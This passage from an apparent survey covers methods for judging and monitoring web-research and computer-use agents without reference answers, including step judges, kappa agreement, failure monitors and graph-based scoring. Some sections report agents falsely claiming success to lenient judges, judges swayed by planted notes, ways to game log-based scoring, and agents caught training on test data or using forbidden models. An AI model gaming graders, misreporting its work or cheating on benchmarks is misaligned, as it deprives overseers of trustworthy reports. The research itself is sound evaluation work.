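| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 20.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with the judge | 17.0 | 44.5 | 62.0 |

The judge learned to rewrite steps from examples by DeepSeek-V3.1, so it may be passing some of that model's search skill on to the weaker agent. This would explain both halves of the table even if the ratings were inaccurate. Rewriting randomly chosen steps would show how much the ratings contribute, but the researchers don't report such a test.

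They also trained agents on runs made with the judge's help. After one round, these agents scored higher than one trained on runs chosen only for their correct answers, by 1.2 points on BrowseComp, 3.7 on BrowseComp-ZH and 3.2 on xbench. Both kinds of training used only runs with correct answers, so this stage required the reference answer again.

### Writing criteria by comparing runs

The four criteria in SRR-Judge came from its designers. ARBOR, the method by Liu and colleagues, has a language model write the criteria during training, by comparing good runs with bad ones:

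1. Of the runs on one question, a program picks the one with the highest F1 against the reference answer, the runner-up and the one with the lowest F1.
2. A larger language model compares them and describes what the better run did differently. Its instructions limit it to search behaviour, such as how the agent wrote its queries or decided when to stop.
3. A judge compares the runs on that question under each new criterion. The criterion survives only if the resulting scores vary enough and correlate with F1.
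4. Once enough criteria have survived, the larger model merges them into general ones that apply to any question. A program later drops a general criterion if it stops separating runs or no longer correlates with F1.

ARBOR's most common criterion was "Precise Entity-Attribute Targeting with Canonical Framing", which it used to score runs on 101 questions. Another criterion is about stopping when the evidence is sufficient.

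During training, two criteria are active at a time. The judge compares pairs of runs under each of them, and a run gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The reward is

F1 + 0.1 × (run's average score − group's average score)

with a smaller weight on negative differences. Correctness therefore decides which runs the model compares, which criteria survive and most of the reward. But the comparison under a finished criterion needs only the two runs, so the same criteria could in principle help to choose between runs on a user's question. Liu and colleagues don't test this use, and their method scores whole runs, not steps.

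If all five Stellen runs answer "Ghent" and the stored answer is "Bruges", F1 is zero for all of them and only the comparison separates them. Unlike IGPO, ARBOR can still favour the run that searched best, because its criteria come from many other questions. Standardising scales this effect up, so it isn't small despite the factor of 0.1. An agent that takes another route is at a disadvantage only if the judge reads "precise targeting" as requiring the agent to look up the designer by name.

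During training of an 8B model, 40.7% of the groups had tied F1 scores, and the comparisons reduced the share of ties to 23.4%. Random scores would also have broken ties, so the trained agent's performance is better evidence of whether the comparisons help. Its average accuracy on four question sets was 61.1%, compared with 56.9% under ordinary GRPO, and the share of exactly matching answers rose from 46.9% to 48.9%. The accuracy scores could be biased because the same model wrote the criteria, compared the runs and graded the answers, but Liu and colleagues found the same trend with an independent grader.

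They also tried checklists that a model wrote for each question from its reference answer. These checklists did not improve on GRPO for the 8B model and lowered the accuracy of a 14B model by 4.1 points. General criteria for good searching worked better than specific ones based on the answer, at least on these fairly short questions.

### How well people agree

Human labels are the obvious standard for a judge that doesn't see the answer, but people don't always agree either. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a paper on agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Two people judged each run on both outcome and process. Outcome was whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and process was how well the agent had carried it out, ignoring obstacles beyond its control. An agent that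 does everything right and then meets a login wall fails on outcome but can get full marks for process.

They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if two people agree no more often than chance. When judging outcome, the two people gave the same verdict on 79.6% of the runs, and the reported kappa was 0.57. This implies that they would have agreed on about 53% by chance, so their agreement was 27 percentage points above chance out of a possible 47. When judging process, they agreed on 72.8% of the runs, and kappa was 0.45.

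The researchers then showed people the verdict of their own judge model, the Universal Verifier, and asked them again:

| Kappa | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, before seeing the verdict | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Two people, afterwards | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Verifier and people, before | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Verifier and people, afterwards | 0.63 | 0.50 |

When the researchers converted people's numerical process scores to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.8, the kappa between two people was only 0.36. The full range of kappa is therefore 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process.

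In the first two rows, agreement on outcome rose from 79.6% to 82.5% after people saw the verdict, but kappa fell. Nearly everyone who changed their judgment switched from success to failure. With more runs labelled as failures, two people would agree more often by chance, so the same level of agreement gives a lower kappa.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and this holds for process. For outcome, their main comparison gives a kappa of 0.58, but it uses labels from people who had already seen the verifier's verdict. With labels made before people saw the verdict, kappa is 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two people. The later labels may well be more accurate, since the verifier flagged failures that people had missed, but they are not independent of the verifier they are supposed to test.

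In this study, "process" means a verdict on the whole run. People who label single steps have agreed more closely when the question was narrower. Fan and colleagues' annotators, who had official solutions to guide them, reached a kappa of 0.767. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two people look for the first mistake in each run. Kappa was 0.77 for whether the run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step the first mistake was in. These values aren't strictly comparable because the kinds of label differ, but they suggest that people agree more easily on where a run first went wrong than on how well it was done.

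### Why 90% accuracy can mean nothing

A judge can match most human step labels and still miss every error. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CUAStepBench, which contains human labels for every step in runs on 278 computer tasks. About 500 of the roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a judge that approves every step without reading it is right about 90% of the time.

The researchers instead report precision, which is the share of flagged steps that really are errors, and recall, which is the share of errors that the judge flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Their own judge, SeekJudge, reads the finished run as a text timeline and requests details from single screenshots when it needs them. With large models, it reaches a precision of 48.7% and a recall of 43.0%. Assuming exactly 500 errors in 5,000 steps, its results and those of some alternatives look like this:

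| Judge | Errors found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every step | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 |
| Flags every step | 500 | 4,500 | 10.0% | 18.2% |
| CUAJudge with an 8B model | 63 | 31 | 90.6% | 21.2% |
| SeekJudge with its own 9B model | 166 | 206 | 89.2% | 38.0% |
| SeekJudge with large models | 215 | 226 | 89.8% | 45.7% |

CUAJudge, an earlier system, is the most accurate judge in the table, but it misses seven out of eight errors. SeekJudge with large models finds more than three times as many errors as CUAJudge, yet is slightly less accurate than simply approving every step. This happens because a judge is more accurate than that baseline only if more than half of the steps it flags are actually wrong.

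Flagging every step already gives an F1 of 18.2%. Another small judge in the comparison, OS-Themis with an 8B model, did worse, at 15.5%. Even the judge with the best score, 45.7%, misses most errors, and about half of its flags are wrong. The benchmark is deliberately hard, because Wan and colleagues kept tasks on which SeekJudge was unsure of the outcome. They don't report how well a person would judge the steps, so it is unclear how much a better judge could raise the score.

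The judge was useful in training despite its weak step labels. Agents trained with SeekJudge's scores succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more test tasks, on average, than agents trained with hand-written rules that check the result. But SeekJudge's default reward adds the *average* step score to a score for the whole run, and every step gets the same advantage, so the gain doesn't depend on the judge picking out the right steps.

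### Finding the first mistake

One wrong step often leads to others, and then the later errors reveal little that is new. In the software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. They therefore ask judges for the first mistake. A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision by the agent, as opposed to a result it received.
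- It was wrong on the evidence available at the time.
- It leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

The second condition is meant to prevent hindsight from affecting the judgments. The third may still allow some hindsight, because people who have read the rest of the run know which paths turned out to be useful.

The Traverse benchmark contains 1,423 runs with an average of 31 steps. The best of six large judge models found the first mistake in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the terminal runs. This is far better than random guessing, but the judge still missed the first mistake in more than two-thirds of the runs. The judges did worse on longer runs, and larger models weren't reliably better.

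Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4B model, on human-labelled steps, and it located mistakes more accurately than the large judge models. Using Scout to choose among several runs by the same agent, instead of relying on a single attempt, raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis, a field that wasn't in its training data. Part of such a gain comes from having several runs to choose from, but Scout also chose better than the large models did. Scout still needs step labels for training, but once trained it can judge many later runs.

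None of these tasks is web research, and the difference could matter. Agents writing software often recovered from mistakes they hadn't noticed, because the program then failed with an error message. An agent that misreads the congress proceedings gets no such message, so it may write "Antwerp" and stop.

### Believing the agent

In that situation, a judge has to notice that the agent's confident conclusion doesn't match the page. Judges of computer-use agents are often bad at this. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs with human verdicts and tested 27 judge models on them. The typical error was to accept a failed run that the agent had declared complete. Judges rejected successful runs much less often. They relied more on the agent's account of what it had done than on the screenshots.

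On 284 especially hard runs, the best judge gave the right verdict less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%, barely better than chance. These figures describe the worst cases, since human annotators had at first disagreed on most of these runs. These errors still matter for training, because an agent rewarded by a lenient judge can learn to claim success more convincingly instead of succeeding more often.

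The human judges failed any run in which the agent didn't obtain or verify its answer in the environment, even if the answer was right. This rule would suit research agents too. Under it, a Stellen agent that answered "Ghent" from memory without checking it would fail.

### Believing a note

*Grounded but Not Immune* tests whether judges can be misled even when they can check the facts for themselves. Its four judges had tools to run code, query databases or inspect files. Each judge assessed a run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the same run three more times with the added claim that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

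The note overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. One of the five datasets, Deep Search, involves checking claims on the open web, so this result extends beyond computer use. Even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the run changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

Some verdicts would have changed without any note. If a judge is right in 80% of individual readings, a new majority vote of three readings is wrong 10.4% of the time. Repeating the judging without the note would measure how often verdicts change by chance. Such changes could account for much of the effect of the casual remark, but hardly for a rate of 40%.

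The two Claude judges usually had the evidence they needed. In 67% of one judge's harmful changes and 75% of the other's, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. Both changed their verdicts more often in runs they investigated for longer, but this may be because harder runs took longer to check. The two open models showed the reverse pattern.

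In four of the five datasets, a note claiming failure misled the judge more than one claiming success. This is consistent with the leniency in OSReward, where nobody suggested a verdict to the judge. A judge can trust the agent too much by default and still give in when told that the agent failed.

A note asserting that a fault was present had much more effect than one asking the judge to check for it. A note inside the recorded run had about half as much effect as one in the judge's instructions. This is relevant to any system that passes one judge's ratings to another, or that shows a judge the agent's own statement that it has "confirmed" something. Collecting each rating before showing the judge anyone else's opinion would be safer, as in the test for hindsight described earlier.

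### Predicting failure from visible behaviour

A monitor can also estimate the risk that a run will fail without judging whether any particular step is right. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that navigate websites. The monitor makes this estimate after each step, using only what an outsider can observe, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden.

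The monitor mainly uses 31 counts, rates and other simple features of the run so far, such as repeated actions, loops and error messages. A second set of features measures how consistent the agent's replies are when it is asked several times what it intends to do next. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the features into a risk estimate.

The training labels come from a judge that reads each failed run after it has ended and looks for the key step, which is the first serious error that the agent never corrects. Every point before the key step counts as on track, and every point from there on as failing. The monitor learns from these labels but has to make its predictions without seeing how the run ends. Labelling entire failed runs as failing would have taught it to flag runs that were still on track.

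In 80.0% of 150 runs, the judge placed the key step within one step of the human label. The labels derived from the two key steps for each point in a run agreed on 89.8% of points, averaged over runs. The second figure is higher partly because a misplaced key step changes only the labels between the two positions. If the judge places the key step of a 20-step run at 12 instead of 10, 18 of the 20 labels still match.

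Across two benchmarks and five agent models, a monitor using only the behavioural features had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.85. This is the chance that the monitor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing point than to one that is on track. Asking the agent how confident it was gave 0.54 to 0.69. Because the labels can only change from on track to failing, knowing how long a run has lasted would help a monitor beat 0.5, so its AUROC shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well it identifies what went wrong.

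A stuck research agent also shows some of these signs, such as repeating a query or reopening the same pages. The monitor might detect the eight fruitless searches in the artist example. It would probably miss the Stellen run in which the agent finds the proceedings, misreads them and stops, because that run contains no loops or errors and looks much like a successful one.

### From computer use to search

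SRR-Judge, ARBOR and the Deep Search part of the confirmation-bias study deal with search agents. CUAStepBench, OSReward, the monitor, and the kappa values for process and outcome all come from work on agents that operate websites or other software. Traverse covers programming, terminal work and data analysis.

The arithmetic behind CUAStepBench also applies to search, but the 90% figure does not. Judging by Fan and colleagues' labels, a judge that approved every step would avoid error on 86% of the steps in successful HotpotQA runs but on only about a third of those in failed runs. A judge's accuracy on search runs would therefore depend heavily on how many of the test runs had failed, so precision and recall for the wrong steps would again be more useful.

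Separating process from outcome should also carry over, with a missing archive or unavailable page in place of a login wall. Rosset and colleagues' warning about judges that write their own checklists should carry over too. An early version of their verifier added three requirements that weren't in the task, such as the price of a ticket, and failed a good run with 5 of 9 points. Without them, the run scored 5 of 6. A judge of the Stellen run could make the same mistake by requiring the designer's name, even if nobody had stored a reference route.

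The error rates are less certain to carry over. A search judge mostly compares text with text, which may be easier than finding the decisive detail in a long series of screenshots. But it also has to decide whether a claim is true of the right person or date, and whether the agent missed a better source.

Judges trained for one kind of task don't always work on another. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can pick the better of two next actions from the history alone, for agents that use various software tools. Many of the open models tested, including reward models built for mathematics or web navigation, had trouble getting above 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Judges the researchers trained on tool use by imitation also lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar tools, while one trained with reinforcement learning improved on both familiar and unfamiliar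 ones. Scout, also trained partly with reinforcement learning, transferred to a new field too, but two cases are too few to show that this kind of training generally helps judges transfer.

Models matched Fan and colleagues' human labels on roughly 70% of steps. This is still the closest thing to a direct measurement for search, although the labeled steps also include other uses of tools.

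## Scoring recorded runs by fixed rules

Because judge models make errors that are hard to predict, some researchers write exact rules for what counts as good searching and have a program apply them to the log of a run, which contains the agent's reasoning, queries and search results. Code that applies a fixed rule gives the same log the same score every time, and anyone can see which rule produced it. In most of these methods, though, a model still interprets the text of the log before the code applies the rules.

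### Two ways for a simple rule to go wrong

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested simple rules in a setting where they knew what had happened. Agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that had a 15% chance of returning a wrong value on each call. A small program then labelled whether the agent had verified its work. It counted a check only if the agent sent the calculator the same calculation again.

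In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent continued with 6, without repeating the call or mentioning the error, and reached the right answer. The program recorded no verification, although the agent had clearly not relied on the calculator. The share of traceable faults that ended in such a silent override ranged from 10% to 85%. The rule can also record verification that didn't happen, because an agent stuck in a loop repeats its calls and appears to be checking them.

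When people reviewed the automatic labels, those for verification were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29, far below the agreement among Fan and colleagues' annotators. Adeniji and colleagues recommend reporting each label with its evidence and stating whether the rule applied to the run and whether something cut the run short.

Search logs have the same ambiguity. A repeated query alone doesn't show whether the agent is stuck in a loop or deliberately checking a result.

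### Scoring how an agent splits a question

Exact matching also treats two queries as different when they ask the same thing in other words. Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, compare meanings instead. They use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and measure the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Their agent can split a query into up to three sub-questions, and they compute three scores:

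- **Answerability** is the average similarity between a sub-question and the top three documents it retrieves. It is meant to show how well the search results address the sub-question.
- **Coverage** is the similarity between the original query and the average of its sub-questions.
- **Split** is each sub-question's similarity to the original query, multiplied by 1 minus its average similarity to the other sub-questions. The program averages the results.

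Suppose the agent splits the Stellen question into two sub-questions, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the original and 0.5 to the other. Coverage is 0.92 and split is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.40, for an average of 0.66. If the agent had written the same sub-question twice, coverage would be 0.80 and split would be zero, for an average of 0.40. Because split falls as the sub-questions become more similar, the formula also penalises repetition in different words.

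That average is the decomposition score, which enters the reward for the whole run:

reward = EM + β(1 − EM) × ½(answerability + decomposition) + format reward

EM is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and β is a fixed weight. The search scores count only when the answer is wrong, so taking an unusual route does not lower a correct run's score.

Petcu and colleagues report gains over Search-R1 of 1.4 to 13.5 percentage points on seven question sets, using a 3B model. Part of the gain comes from letting the agent split queries, because agents trained to do so with only an outcome score also improved on the baseline. The similarity scores seem to add to the gain, mainly on questions that combine several facts.

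Similarity is only a rough measure of usefulness. A page about the history of the Stellen Bridge may closely resemble the query, and so score high on answerability, without mentioning any prize.

### Which search led to which

*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores how an agent used what it found. It turns each run into a graph whose points are the question, every query with its results, and the final answer. An arrow connects one query to a later one that used something the earlier one had found. Arrows also run from the question to queries that address one of its conditions, and from a failed search to the query meant to repair it. A separate point, "prior knowledge", is the source of anything that neither the question nor an earlier result explains.

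Code and a language model share the work:

1. Code extracts the queries and results, detects failed searches, and links a query to the question when it explicitly mentions one of the question's conditions.
2. A model takes one query at a time and decides which earlier results it used. It has to cite a sentence of the agent's reasoning or a passage from a result for every arrow.
3. If several earlier searches explain the same words, the program keeps as few of them as it needs.
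4. The model splits the final answer into separate claims and decides which results support each one. A claim without support gets an arrow from prior knowledge.

To check the graphs, people drew 100 of them by hand. The automatic arrows matched theirs with an average F1 of 0.86, and 0.77 for arrows showing that one search used another's evidence. Dividing the task into small decisions evidently helps a lot. When the researchers asked a model to draw the whole graph at once for 50 of these runs, F1 was 0.07, mostly because the model left out nearly all the arrows.

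The program then takes three measurements, which depend on the type of question. In a *sequential* question, the agent must find one thing before it can look for the next. In a *parallel* question, it can check the conditions in any order.

| | Sequential question | Parallel question |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the path | Share of the evidence arrows leading to the answer that lie on the longest path | Share of those arrows that go directly to the answer |
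| Conditions used | Share of the question's conditions addressed on the longest path | Share addressed by queries that directly support the answer |
| Prior knowledge | Whether it enters the answer directly | How much of it enters the queries that directly support the answer |

The final score standardises the three measurements, adds the first two and subtracts the third. It needs no reference answer.

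The Stellen question's writer intended it to be sequential. The name of the congress links step 1 to step 3. Suppose the agent also uses "Ghent" in its fourth query, and that steps 3 and 4 both support the answer. Four evidence arrows then lead to the answer, and three of them lie on the longest path (1 → 3 → 4 → answer), so the first measurement is 0.75. The dead end doesn't affect it. Step 1, which most answer-keyed scores undervalue, is on the path because the agent used what it found there. The agent also doesn't need to name the designer. But the measurement would have been 1 without the newspaper, which confirms the answer, so it falls when the agent checks its work.

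If the agent misreads the proceedings and answers "Antwerp", no page supports the answer, so the answer gets an arrow from prior knowledge. The arrow exposes an error that a monitor for loops and repetitions would miss, as long as the model drawing the arrows reads the page correctly.

### How well the graph predicts correct answers

Sang and colleagues tested the score on 1,350 runs by five agents. The table gives the score's AUROC for telling each agent's correct runs from its wrong ones, averaged over the agents. The simple counts are the number of queries, the number of pages opened, the length of the log and the share of repeated queries.

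| Questions | Simple counts | Path shape only | With conditions | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, sequential (150) | 0.775 | 0.714 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| WebWalker, parallel (70) | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.840 |
| DeepSearchQA, sequential (25) | 0.553 | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| DeepSearchQA, parallel (25) | 0.541 | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.856 |

On the two larger sets, the shape of the path predicts success no better, or only slightly better, than the simple counts. Run length may explain some of its predictive power, because a run with only two useful searches in a row necessarily has all its arrows on one path, while a long run has more chances to branch. The researchers don't combine the graph with the counts, so it's unclear how much the graph would add among runs of equal length.

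The stronger result comes from checking where the agent uses the question's conditions. On BrowseComp, the share of conditions mentioned anywhere in the queries had an AUROC of 0.459, slightly worse than guessing. Counting only conditions addressed on the longest path raised the AUROC to 0.764. Agents often search for a condition and then ignore the result, which a simple checklist of conditions can't detect.

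The prior-knowledge penalty is less convincing. By itself, it had an AUROC of 0.305 on the parallel DeepSearchQA questions, so it usually penalised correct runs more than incorrect ones. Adding it still improved the combined score slightly.

The score also beat GPT-5.2 at deciding whether an answer was correct, by 77.6% to 73.8%, although GPT-5.2 could read the entire run. But the researchers had chosen the score's pass mark for each agent using other questions with known outcomes, and GPT-5.2 had no such help. GPT-5.2 labeled fewer than half of the correct runs as correct.

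High-scoring runs are much more accurate for some agents than for others. Among the highest-scoring fifth of runs on sequential questions, the Tongyi DeepResearch agent was right 94.3% of the time, while the same software running on Qwen3-32B was right only 20.0% of the time. The score can help a user choose among one agent's runs, but not judge how far to trust an answer from an unfamiliar agent.

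### When score and correctness disagree

The researchers also examined 100 runs in which the score and the outcome clearly disagreed. Of these, 68 scored well but gave a wrong answer. Almost half of the 68 came from the Qwen3 agent, which was right in only 17.8% of its runs, so even its best-scoring runs were bound to include many wrong answers.

Some of these agents searched in an orderly way for the wrong thing. In one BrowseComp run, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It kept collecting facts about them even after finding some that contradicted the question. The run still scored well because its queries used the question's conditions one after another on the path to the answer.

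The other 32 runs had correct answers but low scores. Some of these agents searched far more than necessary. One reached the answer through a series of nearly identical queries, which spread the support over many arrows. A smaller group relied on facts they remembered but hadn't checked.

A judge model chose these explanations from a short list after seeing the reference answer. For a high-scoring wrong run, the options were that the agent had pursued the wrong target, that the answer wasn't specific enough, or that it was uncertain. There was no option for a wrong reference answer. If the stored answer to the Stellen question were "Bruges", the well-supported run ending in "Ghent" would count as a high-scoring error, and the judge would probably label it as a search for the wrong target. The judge also had no option for attributing a low score to a mistake in the graph. The audit shows that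 these kinds of disagreement exist, but not how common each one is.

### Checking beliefs against earlier evidence

An agent can take orderly steps to its answer and still make unsupported claims along the way. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the beliefs an agent states at each step follow from the evidence it has seen so far. It is designed for research tasks without known answers, so it uses no answer key.

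A language model reads the log five steps at a time and extracts two kinds of item. One is an action, such as a test or a change of plan. The other is a statement, such as a belief, a prediction or an assumption. Every item has to quote the log, and code discards it if the quotation doesn't appear word for word in the step it came from. The model then answers narrow questions, such as whether a particular test bears on a particular belief. It answers each question three times, and the majority decides. Code assembles the results and computes nearly every score as

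score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

For example, each belief the agent states counts as one opportunity for it to have evidence. The belief is grounded if a result already in the log settles it. A separate measure checks whether the belief claims more than the results showed. If the log contains no opportunities for a measure, the program leaves that measure unscored rather than giving it a zero. The averages exclude measures with fewer than five opportunities.

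The exact quotations mainly guard against agents that misreport their history. If an agent falsely claims at step 20 that it predicted a result at step 5, code catches this by looking up where the prediction first appeared. This works only if the agent can't edit its log. The lookup also proves only that the words are there, and the model's interpretation of them may still be wrong.

Shi and colleagues also list five ways an agent could write its log to please the scoring rules, with a defence against each:

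- **Stating many trivial hypotheses.** A hypothesis earns nothing until an action tests it.
- **Presenting a tool's output as its own insight.** The program checks when the information first appeared.
- **Citing its own earlier thoughts as evidence.** Only the results of actions count as evidence.
- **Admitting a mistake without correcting it.** The agent's later work has to change.
- **Avoiding predictions that could fail.** Every experiment counts towards the total, whether or not the agent predicted its result.

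The fourth defence has a gap because the score for handling contradicted ideas also gives credit when the agent merely states why an idea failed. Nobody has yet tested how much an agent could raise its scores if it knew the rules.

### What the validation supports

The researchers scored 119 existing runs in which agents trained small language models, designed chips or tried to speed up a training program. None of the tasks was web research.

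The best external check is of the method's separate score for cheating. For 90 runs, auditors of the benchmark they came from had already ruled on whether the agent had trained on test questions or used a forbidden model. The method flagged 23 of these runs, including 10 of the 11 in which the auditors had found a violation. The other 13 aren't necessarily false alarms, because the method also looks for other kinds of cheating, such as rerunning an experiment and keeping the luckiest result.

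The belief scores have no comparable external check. When the same model repeats the scoring, the scores differ by only 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a different judge model, the evidence score changed by 0.16 on average. This is about as large as the typical difference between two agents (0.15), although the comparison involves different tasks and only ten rescored logs. Two groups using different judge models could therefore easily disagree about which agent reasons more carefully.

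The method also depends on agents writing down their reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 for its experiments, while four other models scored 0.42 to 0.51. Shi and colleagues explain that agents that don't log their reasoning score low on this measure. The median run took 652 calls to the judge model, which Shi and colleagues consider too many to use during training.

The same rules could be applied to search, with pages in place of experimental results. But a page contains somebody's claims rather than the observed result of a test, so a belief copied from an unreliable page would count as well supported.

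### Websites with a known internal state

A program can score a run without a model to interpret it if the evaluator builds the whole environment. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* for WebStep, a set of ten artificial websites with 1,800 tasks, such as finding a bag that meets several conditions and adding it to the cart. Each site runs on a simple internal model of its items and pages. When the agent clicks, the internal model changes first and the site draws the new page from it, so the log records exactly what the agent did and which facts it saw.

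Each task has exactly one correct item. The generator can also add decoys that look the same in the search results and differ only on their own pages. Three measurements then need neither annotators nor a judge:

- **Exploration** succeeds if the last item the agent opens before its first attempt at the final action is the correct one.
- **Execution** is the success rate among the runs in which exploration succeeded.
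- **Information coverage** is the share of the relevant facts that appeared on the agent's screen before it acted.

| Agent (%) | Task success | Exploration | Execution | Information coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2 | 66.3 | 86.7 | 89.1 |
| OpenAI agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 96.8 |
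| Claude agent (Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 96.3 |

The three small agents succeed about equally often, but UI-TARS finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl and then makes more mistakes with it. Information coverage is high even for agents that usually fail, so an agent may have a fact on the screen and still not use it. When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the OpenAI and Claude agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the others lost 26% to 49%.

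Chung and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs that had passed through the same internal state, to find where their actions first differed. When a failed run made a mistake at that point, the mistake was most often opening the wrong item.

These measurements are impossible on websites the evaluator doesn't control. The evaluator can't list every item on such a site, prove that only one fits, or know which facts appear on pages the agent didn't open. The site may also change between two runs, so they may not pass through the same state. On the open web, for example, the evaluator would need a list of every page from which an agent could learn where Mara Velten received her prize.

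The exploration score still depends on an answer key even when the states are known, though the generator guarantees that the key is right. The score can also penalise careful checking. An agent fails at exploration if it opens the right item, opens a decoy to rule it out, and then selects the right item from the results list, even though it completes the task.

### Two rules for the Stellen run

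Two simple rules show what such scoring could do for a research agent on the open web. The first asks whether each query was new, meaning that the agent hadn't sent the same words before. The second asks whether a page the agent had already read supported each belief when the agent stated it. The final answer counts as a belief too. The table applies both rules to the original Stellen run and to six variations:

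| Run | Every query new? | Every belief supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The original run, including its dead end | Yes | Yes |
| Step 2 repeats the first query by mistake | No | Yes |
| Step 2 repeats it in different words | Yes | Yes |
| The agent repeats the third query to check the city | No | Yes |
| The agent misreads the proceedings and answers "Antwerp" | Yes | No |
| The agent writes "it was Ghent" before its first search, then confirms it | Yes | No |
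| The agent finds another bridge called Stellen, whose designer won her first prize in Antwerp | Yes | Yes |

The first rule catches the accidental repetition but misses an equally wasteful reworded query, and it penalises a sensible check. An embedding model could recognise the reworded query, but it would probably also flag step 4 of the original run, where the agent looks for a fact it already has.

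The second rule catches the misreading, which is the most valuable result in the table. It also exposes the early guess, even though the answer is right. But code alone can't apply this rule, because a model has to compare the agent's sentence with the page. If the agent doesn't write down its guess, there's nothing to compare. A run without any stated beliefs should therefore get no score, as in Open-Endedness Bench. Otherwise, agents could get full marks by writing nothing.

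Neither rule uses the reference answer or route, so a stored answer of "Bruges" doesn't affect the scores, and the agent doesn't need to learn the designer's name. But the rules don't measure progress either, so the step that leads to a dead end passes as easily as the step that finds the proceedings.

The run with the wrong bridge passes both rules, like the orderly search for Bruno Mars. To catch it, a third rule would have to check that what the agent found meets every condition in the question. That works only if the question contains a detail that distinguishes the two bridges, but the Stellen question gives only the name.
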